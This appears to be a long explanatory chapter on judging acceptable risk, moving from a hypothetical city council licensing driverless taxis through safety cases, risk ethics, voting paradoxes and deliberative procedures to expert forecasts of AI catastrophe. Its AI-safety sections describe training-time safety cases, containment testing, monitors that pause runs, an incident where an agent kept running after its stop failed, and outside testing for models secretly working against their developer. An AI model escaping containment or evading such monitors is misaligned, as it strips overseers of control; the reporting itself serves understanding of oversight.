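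The paper describes what Waymo checks but gives no numerical targets, so a council couldn't learn from it how well a car has to do. Favarò and colleagues think the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They may be right, but without targets outsiders can't tell whether a poor result near cyclists would stop a release or whether good results elsewhere would make up for it. Waymo's low crash rate is some evidence that its process works, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare fault across the whole fleet.

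### Safe on average

Philip Koopman, the critic of net totals, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that being at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions is only one of six requirements for driverless cars. They say companies should also avoid moving risk onto vulnerable people, prevent driving that would count as negligent in a human, follow the industry's own safety standards, reduce the risk from each behaviour as regulators require, and deal with ethical problems such as who takes the blame.

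Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that halves road deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. An engineer who saw that pattern could probably fix the cause, and few parents would accept the overall drop in deaths as a reason not to. They also point out that courts don't let people offset one death against lives saved elsewhere. A driver with a clean forty-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light drunk and hits someone.

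Comparing a system with an average can also lead people to credit the software for safety that comes from something else. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. Their cars still did much better than the American average because they had modern safety equipment that most cars lacked, so a comparison with the average car would have made the feature look like an improvement.

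Waymo's researchers reply that they check both averages and individual behaviour, so they don't have to choose between them. Their criteria cover traffic rules and people outside the car. Koopman and Widen's proposal is stricter because each requirement has to be met separately. They quote another researcher's example of a fleet that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, which he thought might be unacceptable despite the net 900 lives saved. They admit that ruling out such transfers of risk may reduce the total benefit. A councillor who wants to save the most people would have to be persuaded that the restriction is worth the lives it might fail to save, which a safety engineer cannot prove.

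### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers began with rules about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for something closer to a safety case. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In the report, the company must justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect the rebuttals. According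 to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The Code lets companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves, much as the Act does for high-risk systems.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the argument to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. An AI agent can do damage at this stage, before anyone has released it, if it gets out of the environment in which it is practising. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards:

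- training that doesn't reward cheating
- repeated attempts by the developer to break its own containment
- records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards
- live monitoring that can pause a run automatically

The guidelines don't cover the use of the finished model.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it, but wasn't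 sure it would be enough.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring rule under which staff don't have to estimate the probability of disaster before pausing work. Automatic classifiers check the model's activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate. If an alert suggests a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, even when nothing goes wrong.

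### Writing towards the conclusion

A company that writes a safety case usually wants it to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had treated it as paperwork to complete, and that they had missed serious dangers in the aircraft's design, largely because everyone involved assumed that a plane with a thirty-year record must be safe.

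One remedy is to separate the people who write the argument from the people whose work it defends. At Waymo, a team of safety experts writes the argument, the engineers correct mistakes about their own methods, and another reviewer looks for bias. But they all work for Waymo, so the separation protects better against self-deception than against commercial pressure.

OpenAI has invited in four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most, because a clean record in tests and internal use proves much less if monitors can't detect such reasoning.

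The terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they still lack the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

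The objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that only its author has read. It is a weaker reason to go back to a single risk estimate, since an engineer who wants a particular answer can bias that too, with much less work. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned. Robinson thinks the problem lies deeper than rules or documents, and he wants attention to the companies' culture. The Nimrod review is evidence for his view, because the people who prepared that safety case had a procedure and didn't take it seriously.

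### Layers that fail together

Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs also applies to layers of protection. If a taxi's two stopping systems each fail once in 100 emergencies, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause such as a loss of power, both will fail together about once in 1,000 emergencies, ten times as often as if their failures were independent. Koopman and Widen give the example of a power cut that turns off traffic lights for hundreds of cars at once.

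This weakens the result that the council could do without probabilities, because the loss of 25 lives assumes that the limits work. If they fail, the loss is 200 again. In the fault state, the limited licence is worse on average than the pilot if the limits fail more than about 3% of the time. The council therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often they fail. On the consultant's figures, the limited licence is better on average than the pilot unless the limits fail more than 43% of the time. The inspector would prefer refusal if they failed more than about 7% of the time.

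AI training has already produced a case of this kind, in which detecting a problem was of little use because the mechanism for acting on it failed. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm about an agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*).

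Engineers usually respond by building layers that work in different ways and then testing them together. OpenAI has since built a stop control into the system that runs its models, so stopping a model no longer depends on each research project's own shutdown mechanism. The company says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This removes one shared weakness, but others will be harder to remove because AI systems do much of the monitoring, and a monitor trained in the same way as the model it watches may miss the same things. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

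### Limits for a machine that can do anything

A council can list where a driverless taxi may drive and how fast, but such a list is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI agent because nobody can foresee all its uses. In July 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model designed to work on its own for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitors based on those failures, and then restored the model for limited use.

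A developer can limit what an agent can access instead of what people may ask it to do. Three American agencies recommended this in October 2026, in guidance on agents that act without instruction during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main steps (SI, short for "super intelligence", is now the US government's official term for AI). The developer gives each agent only the data, tools and network connections its task requires, and writes down what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that can read a company's accounts but can't make payments can't empty the company's bank account, however it fails. If an agent goes beyond what it is allowed to do, staff shut it down and check that the monitors and barriers work before they restart it.

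Limits on access work much like the cap on the taxi fleet's losses, and they are probably the best available answer for agents with a definite job. But an agent with few permissions is less useful, so customers will press for more. Limits on access also can't prevent harm that an agent can do through conversation alone, such as explaining to someone how to make a weapon.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed limiting capability itself. In December 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that people could lose control even of a system that shared their aims, if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's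 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Developers and whoever enforces the thresholds would need to measure capability in the same way, and they don't yet have a measure that allows this. Altman and Brockman didn't specify who the enforcer would be, and said that society should decide how high to set the thresholds.

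## Settling the values by a fair procedure

Altman and Brockman didn't explain how society would decide on a threshold. The taxi council has a similar problem, because no test of the cars can settle how much weight to give a death they cause. Some philosophers and risk researchers think the council should stop looking for the correct weight. They want it to decide in a way that people who disagree about the weight can accept as fair, even if they lose the vote.

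### Why experts can't discover the acceptable risk

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues that experts should investigate facts and options but leave the decision to politics. Political decisions involve bargaining and take into account harms that nobody can usefully quantify, such as social isolation. The taxis might reduce deaths but also end the bus route on which some pensioners see their friends.

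The higher pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs doesn't show how much risk a city may impose on someone who gets nothing for it. An economist might use that pay to measure acceptable risk, but it shows only what people will accept for themselves in return for money.

Hansson adds that non-experts are right to allow for the experts being wrong. Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, gives an example from nuclear power. Regulators' models predicted less than one large radioactive release per million years of running a reactor. Counting Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima, the actual rate looks more like one per 4,000 years. The Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident, but the models would still be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

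But better models would not have settled every nuclear dispute. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 American report edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, describes the plan to bury radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent billions of dollars studying whether the waste would leak, and convinced many specialists but few Nevadans. Even a perfect estimate of the leak would not have answered opponents, who wanted to know why a state that had no nuclear power stations, and already had the country's nuclear test site, should take everyone else's waste.

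### Exposing a particular person

Suppose a chemical factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will fix it but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas kills ten people on average and sending the repairman kills 0.9, so the manager should send him if only the expected number of deaths matters. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because that would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

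Ten deaths is a lot to accept to avoid that unfairness, and many people would send him. But most of them would probably feel that they owed him a justification, and "the total is lower" is an odd justification to give a man who is about to die. Hansson argues that a council has to justify exposing Ms Smith herself to a risk, and that justifying the risk in general is not enough.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. The right can't be absolute, because every driver slightly endangers everyone nearby, and anyone could then veto all traffic. *Risk Ethics* observes that most people think it wrong to drive with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian but acceptable with a one-in-a-billion chance. But Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, says that a theory of rights that forbids stealing even a pin has no principled place to set a probability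 cutoff. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't help much either, since some would choose the option with the best worst case (maximin) and others the one with the best average outcome.

Hansson reaches his own rule by loosening a very strict one in steps:

1. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless she gains more from it than she loses. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for her.
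2. People may also impose the same risk on each other if all of them gain from the arrangement. Drivers can then share the roads.
3. They may exchange different risks too. One person lives near a factory that makes something you use, and you live near a factory that makes something he uses.
4. Everyone must get a fair share of the advantages. Otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to one class, as long as those workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

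The result is that exposing someone to a risk is permissible only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

A woman who walks everywhere and never takes a taxi may still gain from the taxis, because they replace human drivers who might have hit her. Whether she gains depends on whose deaths the taxis prevent and whose they cause. On the engineers' probabilities, the full licence prevents 94 deaths and causes 42, and these might divide as follows.

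| | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Everyone else | 64 | 7 | +57 |
| Total | 94 | 42 | +52 |

The licence would save lives overall, but pedestrians would be worse off than without the taxis, so under Hansson's rule the council has to change something. It could make the company pay for safer crossings. If these saved ten pedestrians, there would be a net gain of five pedestrian lives. Pedestrians could still complain that 5 lives against 57 is not a fair share.

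Someone who judges policies by their total benefits and harms could reply that almost everyone gains over a lifetime, because most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others. That answers most residents, but not a woman who can't afford taxis, because she shares the risk to pedestrians without the benefits to passengers.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as the "system". The council could point out that the pedestrian also benefits from ambulances and delivery vans, which endanger other people, and claim that she gains overall. If it includes enough of these benefits, it can justify almost any risk. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains that there are only philosophical sketches of which risks are compatible with people's rights. The rule gives the council a much better question to ask about the pedestrian, but people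 will disagree about the answer.

### A vote that goes round in circles

The council could vote. Suppose three councillors have to choose between a full fleet of taxis, a pilot in one district, and no taxis. The transport chair wants as many taxis as possible. A safety campaigner wants the pilot, to find the fault, and would rather have no taxis than a full fleet. The third councillor represents the district where the pilot would take place. She wants no taxis, but if the city insists on them, she would prefer a full fleet so that every district shares the danger.

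| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport chair | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal |
| Safety campaigner | Pilot | Refusal | Full licence |
| District councillor | Refusal | Full licence | Pilot |

The full licence beats the pilot, the pilot beats refusal, and refusal beats the full licence, each by two votes to one. Each councillor has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If the council first votes between the full licence and the pilot, the full licence wins and then loses to refusal. If it first votes between the pilot and refusal, the pilot wins and then loses to the full licence.

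The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, the economist who later worked on irreversible decisions, showed that other voting rules have related problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for any rankings people might have.
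- It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no "dictator", meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Stirling cites this kind of work for the claim that logic can't guarantee that scientific analysis will lead to one answer when people frame a problem differently. That claim is right, but the theorem doesn't support his further claim that definitive science-based decisions are a "contradiction in terms", because a particular group may well have a clear favourite.

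The theorem also leaves the council several ways out. One is to collect more than rankings. Suppose the councillors grade each option instead.

| | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport chair | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Safety campaigner | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| District councillor | Poor | Terrible | Excellent |
| Median grade | Poor | Good | Poor |

The grades are consistent with the same rankings as before, but now the pilot wins. Choosing by the median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. This method requires the councillors to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, the grades give no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

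The cycle also disappears if everyone judges the options on a single scale, such as the number of taxis on the road, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. If the district councillor thought only about the number of taxis, she would rank the pilot above the full licence, and the pilot would win.

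List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, found that discussion tends to bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked without generally making them agree more about what to do. They suggest that people may come to agree on what the choice is about. In a debate on energy, for example, people might all place coal, gas and wind on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, but still prefer different options.

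This would make voting easier, but the district councillor has reason to be wary. Her objection is about which streets get the taxis, and a discussion only of how many taxis there should be would leave that out.

### Analysis and deliberation in turns

Public agencies often finish a risk assessment before they consult anyone. The National Academies recommend involving the people affected from the beginning, because experts can otherwise spend years on a question that nobody else thought important. The process goes roughly like this:

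1. The agency judges how controversial the decision is. A routine permit needs only a standard procedure.
2. Officials, experts and the people affected agree on what the problem is.
3. They choose the options and the kinds of harm to study.
4. Experts do the analysis, protected from political pressure over their findings.
5. Everyone discusses the results, and sends the experts back if the discussion raises new questions.

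A resident can improve the analysis without understanding the software. For the taxis, the company might begin by comparing crash rates. A blind resident then says that she can't hear electric cars coming, so the engineers measure how often the cars detect a person with a white cane. They find a problem at night, and the group adds the option of a licence for daylight hours only.

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, proposes choosing participants according to the kind of problem. Under his scheme, the council wouldn't need a public assembly to settle a simple question, such as one about headlights. The taxi questions below illustrate the scheme.

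| Kind of problem | Taxi question | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Do the headlights meet the legal standard? | Officials and the company |
| Complex | How will 1,000 taxis change the traffic? | Also experts from several fields |
| Uncertain | How much caution does a possible hidden fault justify? | Also organised groups with a stake, such as bus operators and unions |
| Value disagreement | May the city endanger pedestrians to save passengers? | Also the general public |

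The scheme saves time, but somebody has to decide which row a question belongs in. A company that wants to keep the public out can describe a dispute about values as a complex technical problem. The council should therefore let residents challenge the classification.

### Reviewers from outside the profession

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz apply a similar idea to checking the evidence. Scientists normally rely on peer review, in which other specialists look for mistakes. Funtowicz and Ravetz think this isn't enough when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, and a decision is urgent and important. They would extend the review to people who have a stake in the decision or know the local conditions.

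The council could do this with the company's safety case. It would publish a draft and invite comments from outside engineers, paramedics, bus drivers and disabled residents. Each reviewer would check the assumptions they know something about. A paramedic might point out that ambulances wait on the "empty stretch of kerb" where a faulty taxi is meant to stop. The company would then have to answer every objection in writing, and the council would see the objections and answers before it voted.

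The procedure only requires someone to check each claim, though critics worry that it gives uninformed claims the same weight as informed ones. If a resident says that the lidar gives her headaches, the council should check her claim as it would check the paramedic's, rather than accept it just because she lives there. The workload is a more serious problem, since a determined opponent could submit hundreds of objections, and the council would need a way to group them or reject the frivolous ones.

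### Mapping the disagreement

Neither procedure covers what the council should do if people still disagree at the end. Committees usually negotiate a joint statement or average everyone's scores. Stirling prefers multicriteria mapping, a method that keeps the disagreement visible.

An interviewer sees each participant separately. The participant reviews the options, adds any that are missing, and chooses the criteria for judging them. The participant then scores each option on each criterion twice, once on pessimistic assumptions and once on optimistic ones, explains the difference, and gives each criterion a weight. The interviewer multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each option.

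Suppose a transport planner gives 80% of the weight to saving lives and 20% to sharing the danger fairly. He scores the full licence at 30 to 100 for lives and 50 for fairness, so its total ranges from 34 (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50) to 90 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). A cyclist gives the options the same scores for lives, but she gives fairness 70% of the weight and scores the options differently on it.

| | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal |
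|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 34 to 90 | 40 to 64 | 28 |
| Cyclist | 23 to 44 | 40 to 49 | 62 |
| Average of the midpoints | 48 | 48 | 45 |

The average makes the options look about equally good, which neither of them believes. The separate rows are much more useful. The planner prefers the full licence on optimistic assumptions and the pilot on pessimistic ones, so testing for the fault could change his mind. The cyclist prefers refusal even on optimistic assumptions, so the same tests would not change hers. The council might persuade her by changing who bears the risk.

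In 1999 the consumer-goods company Unilever paid for Stirling and his colleagues to map the views of leading science advisers on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. When he presented them to the minister, Mo Mowlam, she liked having the alternatives laid out. This suggests that officials may underestimate how much disagreement a politician can handle, but it is Stirling's own account of one meeting and doesn't show that the map led to a better decision.

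### Agreeing on the pilot for different reasons

Mapping can also reveal agreement that a debate about principles would hide. Given the engineers' probabilities, the pilot is the best option for everyone who counts one death caused as equal to between about 1.4 and 4 deaths prevented. One councillor might choose a weight of 2 because the city is responsible for machines it licenses, and another might choose 3 because pedestrians never agreed to the risk. Both will vote for the pilot tonight, even if they could argue for years about the right weight.

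They don't need to agree on the probabilities either. On the consultant's figures, the pilot is the best option for weights between about 0.6 and 2.1, so anyone whose weight is between 1.4 and 2.1 will choose it whichever adviser they believe.

Sunstein, the critic of precaution, calls this kind of result an incompletely theorized agreement. He developed the idea to explain how judges with different philosophies can agree on a case. They settle the outcome and give modest reasons for it without resolving their deeper disagreements. This lets people reach a decision without giving up their fundamental beliefs.

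Such agreements can be fragile, though. Suppose the pilot goes well, and both councillors now put the chance of the fault at 5%, with the chance of a mixed system still at 20%. The councillor who chose a weight of 2 now prefers the full licence, by 37 to 33. Her colleague with a weight of 3 still prefers the pilot, by 21.5 to 7. The good result has led them to disagree about the licence, even though they agree on all the evidence. The council should therefore decide before the pilot how it will choose afterwards, while neither side knows who will benefit from the rule.

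People outside the range also have to live with the result. The retired inspector still wants the city to refuse the license, and so does anyone who thinks it must never license a machine that will kill. A fair procedure can give them a real chance to change the options, a written answer to their objections and a date for another vote, but it can't guarantee the outcome they want.

### Capture, panels and absent people

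A taxi company can send a lawyer to every meeting, whereas a cyclist has to take the evening off. The National Academies therefore suggest paying for some participants' time, travel and technical advice. Stirling argues that a single official answer is even easier to manipulate than a process that sets out competing views, because lobbyists only have to influence one figure. A 2003 British review of genetically modified crops did set out the competing views, and its minutes still recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. Most committees would not have recorded this pressure, though recording it does not ensure that a committee resists it. The company can also gain a lot by deciding which options are considered, so the council should let other people add some.

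An open meeting attracts people who have strong opinions and time to attend. The events that List and colleagues studied used random samples instead, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. Random selection makes it harder to pack a panel but can miss small groups. If 1% of residents use wheelchairs, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The council could reserve places for people who face unusual risks, but it would then have to defend its choice of groups.

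It is also hard to show that deliberation is worth the money. The National Academies admitted that many of their examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success.

Some of the people affected can't take part. This is a minor problem for a local taxi licence, but an AI model released in one country can endanger people in every other country, and perhaps people who aren't born yet. The National Academies allow surrogates to speak for those who are absent. People in other countries have governments that can speak for them, even if treaty talks are slow. Future people are harder to represent, because they can't dismiss a surrogate who gets their interests wrong.

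Hansson's rule helps somewhat here, because anyone can ask whether a system works to a person's advantage without that person being present. Whoever asks may still guess wrong about what people will value in 2100, which is a reason to prefer decisions that later generations can reverse and to demand a much stronger justification for irreversible ones.

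## How much forecasts of AI harm have been worth

Anyone who speaks for pedestrians, or for people not yet born, still has to know roughly how likely the harm is. The taxi council can learn something about this by testing the cars. Governments deciding about advanced AI have to rely mostly on experts' forecasts, which range from less than one in a thousand to more than one in five for harms that sound similar.

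### What 272 specialists expected

The one-in-five figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT. It used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates separately, read one another's anonymized estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three.

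Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people on their own list, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. About one in five of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some of the 24 categories.

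For each category, the specialists spread 100 points across five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The average estimate for 18 of the 24 categories was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five categories stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

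The one-in-five estimate is for a catastrophe that causes either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a specialist could be expecting one in which nobody dies. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. Equating $100 billion with a million lives values each life at $100,000, around a hundredth of what American regulators usually assume. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI already came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the harms on their list already cost more than that every year.

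The 18 figures also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is. The chance would be at least 85% if the categories were independent, but it could be as low as 21.5% if a single disaster would count in all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined figure, and warn that the risks are probably connected.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in a 2022 tournament. For four months, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events less than two years away. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster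 put it at 1%.

Specialists and superforecasters differed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to figures quoted in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter 0.25% or less.

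Discussion hardly narrowed the gap, though participants could win money for persuading others. Some blamed the format, in which people exchanged written comments and could wait a week for a reply. But a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, so better conversations might not have helped much. Recruitment may also explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup of effective altruists, who as a group worry a good deal about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

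In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds ("1 in…") instead of a percentage. One of its staff thought the wording would affect tournament participants much less, since most of the specialists had considered the question before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold shift would be bigger than the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

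The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, which it surveyed about AI disasters in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers separately for slow and rapid progress in AI. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the superforecasters gave a 70% chance and the experts gave 62%.

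Some people at AI companies give far higher probabilities of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was over 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

| Forecast | Harm | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |
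| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | Deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 AI specialists | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | 2036 | Over 10% |

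Much of the spread arises because the forecasts cover different harms and dates. Someone could accept the first three rows without contradiction. But Hubinger and the superforecasters disagree, because his estimate of the risk over the next ten years is at least 26 times their estimate for the rest of the century.

When economists talk about AI risk, they often mean risk to financial markets and the wider economy. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column introducing a poll of economists that September, mentions extinction but soon turns to the fear that AI companies are overvalued, and that investment has grown so large (about $800 billion in 2026 from the biggest data-centre companies) that a slump could hurt the whole economy. The economists were asked how worrying this is. Their answers are useful to a finance ministry, but they can't be used to confirm or refute any row of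 the table.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
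| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes shouldn't be counted separately, since anyone who expected slow progress in general would have made them all. They still show that forecasting elections and wars well doesn't guarantee forecasting AI well. The same superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

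Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than simple formulas that either assumed nothing would change or extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

Later forecasts of AI progress have been better on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, and others had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its newer panel was also underestimating benchmark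 progress.

People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers. The institute's panel does expect more danger if progress is rapid, but an ability doesn't turn into harm by itself, and the world may change more slowly than benchmark scores do. An older analysis published by the foundation Open Philanthropy found that forecasts on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

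The tournament offers a more direct test, because the institute could compare participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. It found almost no connection. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. One likely reason is that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions. If both groups expect the same things to happen by 2025, what happens by then can't show which group is right about 2100.

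### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Estimates of rare disasters have sometimes been informative. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. Comparing that record with the engineers' estimate of about 1 in 100 slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman collected some of their figures after the *Challenger* disaster. The 110 flights that followed are a fairer test, and NASA lost one more shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights was 67% at the engineers' rate and about 0.1% at the managers' rate of about 1 in 100,000.

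A judgement can be very informative even when nobody can prove it, and a council that dismissed both figures as guesses would have ignored a useful warning. The case also shows why it matters what each forecaster stands to gain, since NASA's managers had a programme to defend. Incentives in AI are harder to judge. The companies want to sell their products, but some critics quoted by the L.A. Times suspect them of exaggerating the danger to attract rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

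Unlike Hubinger, though, the NASA engineers could draw on about 2,900 earlier rocket launches, of which 121 had failed, and they knew which parts of the shuttle had been giving trouble. Nobody has a record of earlier superintelligent systems from which to estimate how often they get out of control.

### Numbers a government can't explain

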